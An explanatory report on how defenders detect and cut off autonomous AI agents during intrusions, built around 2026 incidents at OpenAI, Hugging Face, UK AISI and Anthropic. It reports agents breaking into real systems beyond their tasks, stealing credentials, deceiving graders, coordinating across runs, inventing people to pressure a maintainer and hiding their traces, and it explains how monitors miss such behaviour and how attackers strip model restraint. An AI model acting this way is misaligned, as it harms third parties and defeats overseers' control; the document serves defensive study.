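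The best of these signs is that the attacker followed an instruction Sysdig had hidden in an error message as a trap, and sent a request to the address it named. A person would most likely have skipped over that text, whereas a language model takes in the whole message. The attacker also separated the results of its commands with labels and tested its method of delivering code on harmless samples before using it for real, but an ordinary script could do both, so they add little. The trap is good evidence that a model was reading the output, but it can't rule out a person who chose the victim and checked in now and then.

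It also suggests that at least part of the system was a decoy. If so, nobody was trying to stop the agent, and the case would be a poor guide to attacks on a defended network. Sysdig also has an obvious interest in publishing striking cases. Its most alarming one is JADEPUFFER, which it calls the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from beginning to end. In a ransomware attack, the most important deadline is the moment the attacker locks the victim's files, because cutting off the agent after that no longer protects them.

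Figures for intrusions in general come from much larger samples, but they measure different intervals. CrowdStrike, a security company, tracks breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another machine. Its 2026 Global Threat Report gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection. Its M-Trends 2026 report gives a median of 14 days for cases Mandiant investigated in 2025.

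Breakout time is one possible value of P, for a defender who wants to keep an intruder on the first machine. Dwell time is roughly D. Subtracting one figure from the other isn't valid, because the two companies studied different sets of victims and Mandiant's includes victims of patient spies as well as thieves. Still, the 14-day dwell time is about 700 times the 29-minute breakout time. Neither figure separates intrusions that used AI from those that did not. Most of the gap long predates AI agents, and Schwartau's condition already failed against many ordinary intruders, often by days.

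### Are agents too fast to stop?

Human defenders may have time to respond to some intrusions, although Clark writes that a badly configured container now allows a takeover "at machine speed". Agents had administrator rights on OpenAI's package server for more than eight days in June and July, and they were inside Hugging Face's production systems for well over two days. Mexico Business News gives about three days before detection, which is longer than the record of the workers allows unless the count starts on 10 July, when agents found customers' access tokens. ai-era.pages.dev's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign in which one person used two AI services against nine government targets for about seven weeks. Because a person directed it, that campaign is weak evidence about autonomous agents, but it does show that AI help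 doesn't make every campaign short.

In each of these cases, the defenders ran out of time because they did not recognise the intrusion, or recognised part of it and let it continue, rather than because the agents were quick.

The claim is much stronger for single steps. On 11 July an agent uploaded its prepared dataset at 04:35, and three minutes later it had the worker's secrets. An on-call engineer can't read an alert, work out what it means and close the route in three minutes. Once an agent holds a valid key, it may use it within seconds. Unless the response is automatic, a defender who plans to step in between the theft of a credential and its use will nearly always be too late.

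But an intrusion consists of many such steps, and the intruder spends much of the time finding the next one. At Hugging Face, eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak and the first command. The agents already had credentials, but they still needed a way to make a worker run their code. That interval was the defenders' best opportunity. If someone had noticed the odd dataset and switched off dataset processing in that time, the agents would never have got onto the machines.

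The operator can have even longer. OpenAI now runs monitoring that reads its models' written reasoning, though it wasn't running on these tests. According to breached.company, OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents touched any Hugging Face system. If OpenAI is right, the operator could have met Schwartau's condition with a day to spare, while the target had at most 26 minutes to stop the first stolen credentials from spreading.

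### What many runs at once change

Parallel runs can greatly shorten an agent's search for an opening. Suppose one of 1,000 possible openings works, and each takes three minutes to try. A single run would need up to 50 hours, while a hundred runs that divide the list perfectly would need up to half an hour.

Agents can't work in parallel on steps that depend on one another. They can't use a key until one of them has stolen it, and a hundred agents waiting for a host to start will wait as long as one. The July agents also divided their work imperfectly. Wijk and colleagues describe agents inventing signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep out of each other's way, and quote a leading coordinator complaining of "too many duplicate efforts". After an agent posted a working copy of the first dataset attack on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in, but it still took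 them until the afternoon to run a command.

The larger change is that a failed attempt can matter less to a group of agents than to a lone intruder, who avoids risks that might end the intrusion. On the message board, some agents deliberately took such risks for the group. Wijk and colleagues found "recruiters" that looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information. Agents also set up automatic messages that would report back after they had submitted their answers and stopped. A defender who cuts off one run may therefore be ending a run that the group was already willing to lose.

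Parallel runs also shorten P for later agents. After the first leak, it took eleven and a half hours of searching to run the first command on a Hugging Face worker. Because the method was then known, agents had confirmation less than two hours later that their code was running on several workers. When OpenAI put its rebuilt package server into service in July, new runs were back on the internet within about three hours of starting. The time the first agent needed is therefore too generous a target for D + R, and the relevant P is that of an agent that starts with everything the earlier ones found out.

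## Who should decide to cut the agent off, and on what evidence?

Stopping an agent requires five steps: a sensor records a signal, software or an analyst links it with other signals, somebody gets an alert, somebody decides what to do, and somebody cuts the agent off. In Schwartau's condition, the first three steps roughly make up the detection latency, and the last two roughly make up the response time. Each step stalled at least once in the summer of 2026.

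| Stage | How it can stall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | No sensor covers the place where the agent acts | OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor on the ExploitGym tests |
| Linking | Warnings sit in separate tools, and each looks harmless | Hugging Face's warnings came from several layers of monitoring |
| Alerting | The priority is too low to page anyone | Hugging Face's warnings kept a low priority over the weekend |
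| Deciding | Staff take the activity for a normal part of the job | OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June |
| Cutting | Staff cannot quickly find or stop the right programs | OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July but had fully blocked new ones only by the 20th |

Speeding up one stage does little if another takes most of the time. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, reports that its own security team cut its time to sort an alert from 30 minutes to under 3. The same saving would have taken less than half an hour off the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert of 19 July and the first stopped runs.

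Linking signals matters because most signals have an innocent cause when they occur alone. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each day one in a hundred makes an unusual login request and one in a hundred starts an unfamiliar program, all for harmless reasons. Each signal alone would produce 100 false alarms a day, but if the two are unrelated, only about one machine a day would show both. In practice they are often related, since a software update can cause both, so linking them prevents fewer false alarms than this example suggests.

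Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, argues that linking the anomalies caught the intrusion, because separately they were just noise. Others disagree about when the anomalies were linked. noze reports that nobody combined the warnings while the attack was running, but the security company Anzenna describes them as "Correlated correctly, never paged". Hugging Face's new rule about paging a responder within minutes addresses the main fault if Anzenna is right, but it may not be enough if noze is, because it applies only to signals already rated as severe.

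Cardiet also contrasts a weekend of attack with an hour of response. Hugging Face's AI tools supposedly took that hour to reconstruct the attack from the logs, though Hugging Face itself wrote of "hours". Either way, the reconstruction helps with the clean-up but does not shorten the delay before someone cuts the agent off.

### Signals of escalation

An agent that is escalating its privileges does many of the same things as ordinary automation, such as logging in, reading files and starting containers. Elastic therefore recommends alerting on outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or contacting an unusual address, even when the company trusts the program. Repeated software installations on a build machine are mostly noise, but a legitimate dataset worker that starts reading cloud credentials should trigger an alert.

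Unusual identity requests are among the earliest signals. An intruder who has just stolen a key often doesn't know whose it is or what it opens, so they ask the cloud provider or the cluster. An ordinary program rarely needs to make these requests, because whoever wrote it already knew the answers. The July agents made such requests at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's alert of 19 July also concerned unusual identity-related calls. Elastic has a rule that raises an alert the first time an identity makes such a request. Developers make the same requests when working out why a new program can't log in, so this rule will produce false alarms whenever a company installs something new.

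Refused requests are a related signal. At Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a worker's credentials to request lists of a cluster's contents and its secrets, and the cluster denied the requests. A program that has done the same job for months seldom requests things it isn't allowed to have. Cardiet describes a similar case at Britain's AI Security Institute, where a model given a misconfigured test that was impossible to solve ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

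A third sign is a workload's credential being used from an unexpected place. The retailer's invoice program always runs in the invoice cluster, so its token should never arrive from an address in another country. In the intrusion that Sysdig timed at under an hour, the attacker used two stolen cloud credentials through a pool of 11 internet addresses, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. Blocking one of those addresses would have achieved little, but a rule that flags one credential used from several addresses could have caught the intrusion. This sign disappears if the agent uses the credential on the machine it was stolen from, and weakens once the agent is inside the company's private network.

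A new privileged container, meaning one with wide access to the machine it runs on, is stronger evidence because few programs need one, and a company can keep a list of the monitoring and storage software that does. But the signal comes late, because an agent that can create such a container already has high permissions. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created their first one four and a half hours after the alert. Some of the containers created that day were gone by 17:11, about half an hour later, so a check that only lists running containers once an hour could have missed them.

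Other signs suggest that the intruder is an agent and not a person. Elastic's list, which draws on what Hugging Face's responders noticed, includes repeating an action that has already worked, following a skilful step with a malformed command, and leaving encryption keys behind. Elastic advises using these signs only as context for other alerts. They can still help a target estimate how soon the next step may come. References to a benchmark, which also appeared in the July traces, may even suggest who the operator is.

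### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that no real program uses and that a defender leaves where an intruder is likely to find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with it, so an attempt is much better evidence of an intrusion than an unusual login with a real key. Most false alarms come from employees who find the decoy and try it, or from security tools that test whether exposed keys still work.

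OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research systems, along with automatic probes that check whether its defences react. Its technical report gives no detection rate for the tripwires. In May, an attacking agent obeyed an instruction that Sysdig had hidden, but that is a single success with a different kind of trap, so it can't provide a rate either.

The July agents usually tested the real credentials they found, which suggests they would have tested decoys too. The agent that found the 14 user tokens of 10 July confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform before it shared the tokens. If a decoy had been among them, an agent would probably have used it within hours, nearly a day before the first leak from a worker.

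However, the agents held some credentials for longer before using them. They took the key to Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 on 11 July and used it to join the network at 22:59 the next day, almost 27 hours later. If that key had been a decoy, its use would have raised an alarm about 15 hours before the agents' last recorded action, but after they had collected the production database credentials.

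A defender can avoid that wait by putting a decoy in the store of secrets and raising an alarm when anyone reads it. A decoy among the secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July would have given responders an unambiguous warning at about 14:43, almost three hours before they began stopping the runs. Backup software that reads the whole store would also set off the alarm, so the defender has to exempt it. An agent that takes over the backup software can then read the decoy without setting off the alarm.

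### How many alerts are real?

A monitor's detection rate is the share of real intrusions it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity it flags. Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm staff with false alarms when intrusions are rare.

Suppose an operator launches 50,000 agent runs a day and ten of them try to break out. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. That makes nine real alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of alerts are real. A responder who has dismissed five false alerts in a row may well dismiss the sixth alert even if it is real.

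The available figures for real monitors are less complete. LLMBase reports that an earlier OpenAI system for watching internal coding agents flagged about 1,000 conversations at moderate severity. All of them needed human review, which would take 500 hours at half an hour each. Many of the flagged conversations came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity, which could mean that nothing serious happened or that the monitor missed it. We can't calculate the monitor's false-alarm rate or its miss rate without knowing how many harmless conversations it read and how many bad ones it overlooked.

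OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's current system: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by the human response. These layers can save staff time if each one discards false alarms and passes on the rest, but they can also discard real alerts. If each of four layers passes on 95% of the real cases that reach it, people will see only about 81% of all real cases.

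### OpenAI's rules for pausing

After the incident, OpenAI connected its monitors of written reasoning to a system that notifies security and research staff. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as those for a model violating a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

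The important change is that when nobody is sure whether something is wrong, responders now need proof that nothing is before they let a run continue. Previously, the run could continue while they looked for proof of a problem.

These deadlines could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came from a different tool at 12:03, but if the deadlines had applied to it, staff would have known by 12:33 and paused the activity by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that responders could tell what to pause, and the link to ExploitGym emerged only later. OpenAI is developing a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of workload. Responders who suspect an evaluation but don't know which one could then stop them all and identify the source afterwards.

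The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. Within 30 minutes, a responder could have judged the port sweep normal for ExploitGym, called the alert a false positive and let the run continue. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation would probably have helped more, because it includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and the agents were doing both.

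OpenAI is still working out who has the final say, including who may approve a restart. A reasonable division would let any one of the three teams pause a run but require all of them to agree before it resumes, because a mistaken restart can set off another intrusion, as in July, while a mistaken pause loses some research time. The target of an intrusion needs a similar arrangement, because if an engineer at Hugging Face had to wake a director before switching off dataset processing, every response would take at least as long as the phone call.

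### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the company found that the models were very explicit in their reasoning about how they meant to deceive the automatic graders, but a live test would be stronger evidence.

The company knew what it was looking for. It writes that it used "the benefit of hindsight" to get better at finding this kind of behaviour in its reviews of past runs. If those improvements also went into the monitor, then the monitor was built partly on the July incident and might miss a different attack. The estimate also doesn't include a count of false alarms. A monitor that would have paged staff before the breach might also have paged them 50 times that week about harmless runs, and the important page could then have had the same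 outcome as the warning of 27 June.

A recorded run also can't react to being blocked or monitored. In a live test, an agent that was blocked might try something else, and a model that had learned that someone reads its reasoning might write less of it down. Finally, a page is only the third of the five stages, and the estimate doesn't account for how long people would have taken to stop the runs.

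A better test would hide simulated break-outs among ordinary runs without warning the people on call. OpenAI could then measure how many break-outs the monitor caught, how many false alarms it sent in the same period, and how many minutes passed before the runs stopped. OpenAI now tests its monitors on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents.

### Human approval or automatic containment

Human approval is too slow for some of the steps described earlier. For example, the first secrets leaked three minutes after the upload of the malicious dataset. As a compromise, OpenAI is building a system that pages staff and ends the evaluation automatically if they don't respond within a short time. Staff who respond in time can still prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

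Software can also check each action before it takes effect. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. However, one missed action may be all an agent needs, and OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

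Elastic's recommended prevention rules mostly cover what a single program does on one machine, such as a web server downloading and running code, which suggests that automatic blocking is easiest there. Elastic lists new privileged containers and stolen cloud credentials under detection, which leaves the response to somebody else. One likely reason for the split is that stopping one program by mistake does less damage than cutting off an identity that half the company's services use.

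The retailer from the first section can put rough numbers on this choice. Suppose an alert arrives and checking it takes t minutes. If the alert is real, each minute of delay costs L dollars. If it is false, an immediate cut costs F dollars in lost business. Call the probability that the alert is real p. Checking first then has an expected cost of p × L × t, and cutting first has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. (The retailer has to make the cut in any case if the alert is real, so the outage counts only when it is false.) Cutting first is cheaper when

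p > F / (F + L × t)

If a minute of delay costs $1,000, the thresholds are as follows.

| What the retailer cuts | Cost if the alert is false | Cut first if p exceeds (30-minute check) | Cut first if p exceeds (5-minute check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | $300 | 1% | 6% |
| The invoice cluster | $6,000 | 17% | 55% |
| Both clusters | $60,000 | 67% | 92% |

In the earlier example, 15% of the monitor's alerts were real. On that evidence, the retailer should suspend a single token automatically but check before shutting down either cluster, although the invoice cluster is a close call if the check takes half an hour. Perhaps nine in ten alerts from a decoy credential are real, so such an alert would justify shutting down both clusters immediately unless somebody could check within five minutes.

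L is the least reliable number because the harm comes in bursts, so no average per minute fits for long. The retailer could use a higher L for alerts that involve credentials. An attacker who knows the rules may also set off false alarms on purpose to make the retailer shut down its own business, which is a good reason to make automatic cuts small and easy to reverse.

### Watching longer

Responders sometimes deliberately delay cutting off an intruder, because one who loses a single foothold learns that somebody has noticed and may use the others to hide or do damage before losing those too. If responders watch quietly first, they can identify every foothold and then remove them all at once. This can work well against a patient human spy who has been in the network for months, because another day of watching adds little to the harm.

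Rapid7, another security company, points out that many ways of responding assume some time between the stages of an attack, and that an agent may pause less between them. Responders who keep watching must then find footholds faster than the agent adds them. Suppose they begin with ten unknown footholds and identify three an hour. If the agent adds one an hour, they will have the full list after five hours. If it adds three an hour, they will never have the full list, and the agent is also copying data in the meantime. At Hugging Face, agents added several workers in less than two hours.

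The defender also doesn't need to keep the agent running to collect evidence. During its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", Hugging Face obtained the launchpad logs it used for most of its reconstruction, according to the company's summary in Schneier on Security. A defender can often cut a machine's network access, copy its disk and memory, and then study the copies without the agent gaining more access.

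Watching makes more sense when the agent can reach only decoys, as may have been the case in Sysdig's experiment. On a production network, responders who want to wait should agree beforehand on a time limit and on events that end the wait at once, such as a new privileged container or any read of the secrets store. After cutting the agent off, they can still find footholds they missed. If a revoked key keeps appearing in failed logins, somebody still has it, and the logins' source addresses may lead to a machine the responders overlooked.

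## Can the agent itself be switched off?

Responders trying to cut off an agent may not have access to the program running it. What they can still stop depends on whether they work for the operator, the target, or the model provider (the company that sells access to the model).

| Who acts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The loop, in one run or many | Programs the agent started on the target, and runs the operator overlooked |
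| Model provider | Every loop that uses the suspended account or key | The same programs, and a loop that switches to another account or model |
| Target | Programs on its own machines | The loop, which can start new programs wherever it still has access |

An operator that knows which runs to stop can stop them quickly. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks and had deliberately given them internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

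The institute was much faster than OpenAI had been on 19 July, but it probably had the easier job, because its exercise had only 122 runs and the traffic came from a known test system. The institute's agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, so even its one-hour shutdown came about three days late.

### Suspending an account

Before a model provider can cut off an attacker's agent, it has to work out which of its customers is the attacker.

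In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the activity to a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. During the ten days it took to map the operation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

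Ten days is fast for an investigation of a spying campaign, but too slow to keep an agent away from a target's data. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted less than two and a half days from the first leak to the last recorded action.

Providers have a better chance against malware (harmful software) that contacts a model from the victim's machine. Such a program must carry a key for the provider's service, and anybody who captures a copy can extract the key and report it. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), from the security company SentinelOne, describes a search for programs of this kind. One of them, LameHug, sent requests to an open model that Hugging Face hosted and got back commands for collecting documents and details of the computer.

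Revoking the key cuts off the supply of commands. LameHug's developer seems to have expected this, because the program came with 284 keys and can keep working until the provider has revoked them all. Revocation doesn't remove the malware from the machine or bring back documents it has already sent, and any part of the program that works without a model keeps running.

### Models on the attacker's own hardware

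If the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it on a machine they control, no provider can suspend their account, filter the requests, or look them up later. The developer that published the model can't recall the downloaded copies either.

Large models need expensive machines, so many attackers presumably rent them, and a hosting company can switch off an attacker's machines once it has identified them. But there are far more hosting companies than leading model providers, and a host may see only a busy machine. If the attacker owns the hardware, only the police can switch it off, and they have to find it first. The target usually can't tell which of these situations it faces, because the traffic comes from a launchpad and looks much the same in each.

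### What a halted run leaves behind

Stopping the loop prevents new decisions, but the agent may already have started processes that can run without them. The control script on Hugging Face's workers, for example, kept checking for commands whether or not an agent was there to write them. Each time it started on a worker, it also uploaded that machine's details and temporary cloud credentials to a public dataset. OpenAI reports that an agent in a separate evaluation collected four files of results from the dataset without contacting the workers.

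Hugging Face could kill the script on each worker it found. It also hosted the dataset that carried the commands, so it could cut off every copy at once by locking that dataset. Few other targets would have this advantage, because an intruder would normally keep the commands on somebody else's service.

Tokens can also remain valid after a run ends. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's package server to issue access tokens valid for a year, but failed to use them to gain administrator rights. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells identity security, notes that the tokens agents created inside Hugging Face's clusters on 11 July were valid for 24 hours. When a large share of the runs ended early the next morning, those tokens were still valid for most of a day. The signing key that agents stole from OpenAI had no such limit, and agents in a later run used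 it after six days.

An agent can also leave behind code that runs later. From 9 July, agents at OpenAI tried to replace a trusted container image (the template for starting new containers) with one of their own. They got the package server to store their version under the trusted name. Any container that OpenAI started from that copy would have run the agents' code, even if every agent had stopped by then. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

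An agent can leave notes and tools where neither the operator nor the target can delete them. During the UK AISI tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The institute had to work with GitHub to remove the material.

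Parallel runs can reach the same target without any notes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target, found the real company online and broke into it. Ending one run would not have affected the other three, because each had the same model, task and opportunity for error.

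### OpenAI's shutdown tools

OpenAI is developing tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent or task, so responders would not have to find each run individually. Selecting ExploitGym should stop all its runs, whichever model they use, and selecting the research model should stop all of that model's runs, whatever the task. Selecting a workload could presumably stop all cybersecurity evaluations at once.

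The events of 2026 suggest that responders will need all of these options. If OpenAI had stopped only the research model on 13 July, it would have missed the agents that reused the stolen signing key on the 19th, because they ran on a different model. If it had stopped only ExploitGym in May, it would have missed the first agents to leave each other notes on the package server, because those agents were in training runs.

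This kind of tool needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI lacked one in July, when it overlooked a checkpoint from the research model's family. The tool also has to prevent new runs from starting, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym, or automatic scheduling may replace the runs it has just ended.

The tool's effectiveness also depends on what it shuts off. Deleting a run's container takes away its workspace, but on 19 July agents were creating containers of their own. Stopping the program that runs the loop is more reliable if responders can find every copy of it. Refusing requests at the service that runs the model stops all the copies, including any that responders don't know about. For the research model, this would have disrupted few people, because only a small number of staff used it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had to separate the evaluations from its customers' requests,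 or cut off both.

The agents could also attack the shutdown tool. If its credentials had been in the store they read on 19 July, they could have taken it over. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the systems meant to control them. The tool should therefore run separately from the agents, with credentials that no agent can reach.

### An agent that stopped

An agent might also stop on its own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

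Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, did not know about the open connection until the review in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. So whether an attack stopped depended largely on the model, and the three models behaved differently.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real. It carried on in every one, in two cases on the reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.
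- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had earlier reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.
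- **An internal research model** lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It looked for a replacement online and broke into a real company's systems, which it took for other contestants' targets. When it recognised the company as real, it declared it out of scope and stopped attacking.

At the time, Anthropic saw grounds for "cautious optimism" because the newest of the three models had stopped. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, also found this encouraging in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written the next day. He still advised defenders to use fixed controls wherever they can and to treat a model's restraint as an additional layer.

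A follow-up assessment by Anthropic made the stop look much less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the research model from the moment it recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half the runs would still be going after about 120 more actions. But if a model that has reasoned its way past one warning tends to do the same with the next, the chances aren't independent and some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

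The original stop also came late. The model recognised the company more than 450 actions after starting to break into neighbouring systems. By then it had downloaded files and installed a script for remote control, and stopping the attack doesn't remove either.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Since the follow-up, it has described the models as reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. For example, when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command's output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1%. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target after it was unable to abort its task.

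### Making it easier to stop

Some of Anthropic's experiments suggest that an operator can make stopping more likely. In one, the researchers changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When they replayed the moment at which the practice target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. When they replayed a later point, after the model had gone looking for alternatives and was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of cases. An exit command takes the operator little effort to add, and it could have prevented this break-in.

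In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An operator could have the program repeat the reminder at every turn, but Anthropic tested only a single reminder, and a model might well learn to work around a message it has read many times.

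A target could try something similar, since it controls some of the text that the agent reads. Anthropic added a line to a command's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not part of a replica. In replays with that line, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Weaker hints, such as genuine-looking certificates, made the model more likely to mention that the system might be real but did not clearly change its actions. A company could put an unambiguous notice in its error messages and login pages. This would cost almost nothing, but I would not expect it to stop an agent whose operator had told it to ignore such notices.

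### The replays at UK AISI

The UK AISI incident gives more reason for doubt. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but in others the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

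In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A defender who confronts an agent may therefore only prompt it to hide its traces.

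To find out why the model had behaved like this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran models through it. They also asked the models what was in scope and who might be harmed. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

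UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, though, a single clear line kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks and presented the information differently. But a target can't experiment on an intruder's agent beforehand to find out which wording of a warning notice works.

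The targets in the replays really were simulated, which is an unavoidable weakness. A model that attacks because it thinks it is in a simulation is therefore right about that, even if its reasons are poor, and it might behave better on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the attacks as important evidence anyway. I think they are right, because Mythos 5 had reasoned in much the same way during the original incident, which involved real people.

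### Relying on the model's restraint

Anthropic built a capture-the-flag test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of the earlier level when the models ran with the instructions and software that its customers' programming agents use.

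Those are large improvements, but defenders also have to consider the number of agents. If OpenAI's reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, up to seven would have remained, and these could still have shared what they found.

Attackers can also undo the improvements. In the replays, the research model never backed off when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated. An attacker can put a similar statement in the agent's task. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests. Attackers who run an open model on their own hardware can also retrain it until it no longer refuses.

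Automatic filters outside the model are a more dependable way to stop an agent, at least where a provider runs them. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July, but it had switched them off for the evaluations. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

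## Does revoking credentials lock the agent out?

When nobody can stop the agent itself, the target can still revoke the credentials it issued, but many keep working for minutes or hours afterwards. An agent that still controls the source of a credential can also collect the replacement, so responders have to revoke the agent's access to that source first.

### Looking up a credential or checking its signature

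Some services check a credential with its issuer at every use. For example, a service that receives an API key, a long random string that identifies a program, normally compares it with the issuer's list of valid keys. The issuer revokes the key by taking it off the list. But every request then needs a lookup, and nobody gets in while the list is unavailable.

A self-contained token, usually a JSON Web Token on the web, names its holder, gives an expiry time and carries a signature made with the issuer's signing key. The service checks the signature with the matching public key. It doesn't contact the issuer, so it keeps accepting the token until the expiry time, even if the issuer has closed the account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives an example from Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, where tokens generally last an hour. After an administrator deletes a user's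 account, the service may take up to an hour to respond.

OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to an account, combines the two methods. A program gets a short-lived access token, which it shows to the services it uses, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it shows only to the issuer to get new access tokens. Microsoft's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes and its refresh tokens last 14 days or more, according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024). If a responder revokes only the refresh token, the agent can't get another access token, but the one it already has may keep working for over an hour.

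*Permissions for temporary security credentials*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, explains that nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire, but that AWS evaluates their permissions at each request. A responder can therefore remove all the permissions while the credentials are still valid.

Revocation isn't immediate even with a lookup, because large issuers spread their records over many servers and a deletion takes time to reach them all. Leon measured this delay in ten trials in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Each time, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until Google had rejected every request for several minutes. The last successful request came between 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another. Even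 at 5%, a program sending four requests a second would get about twelve through every minute.

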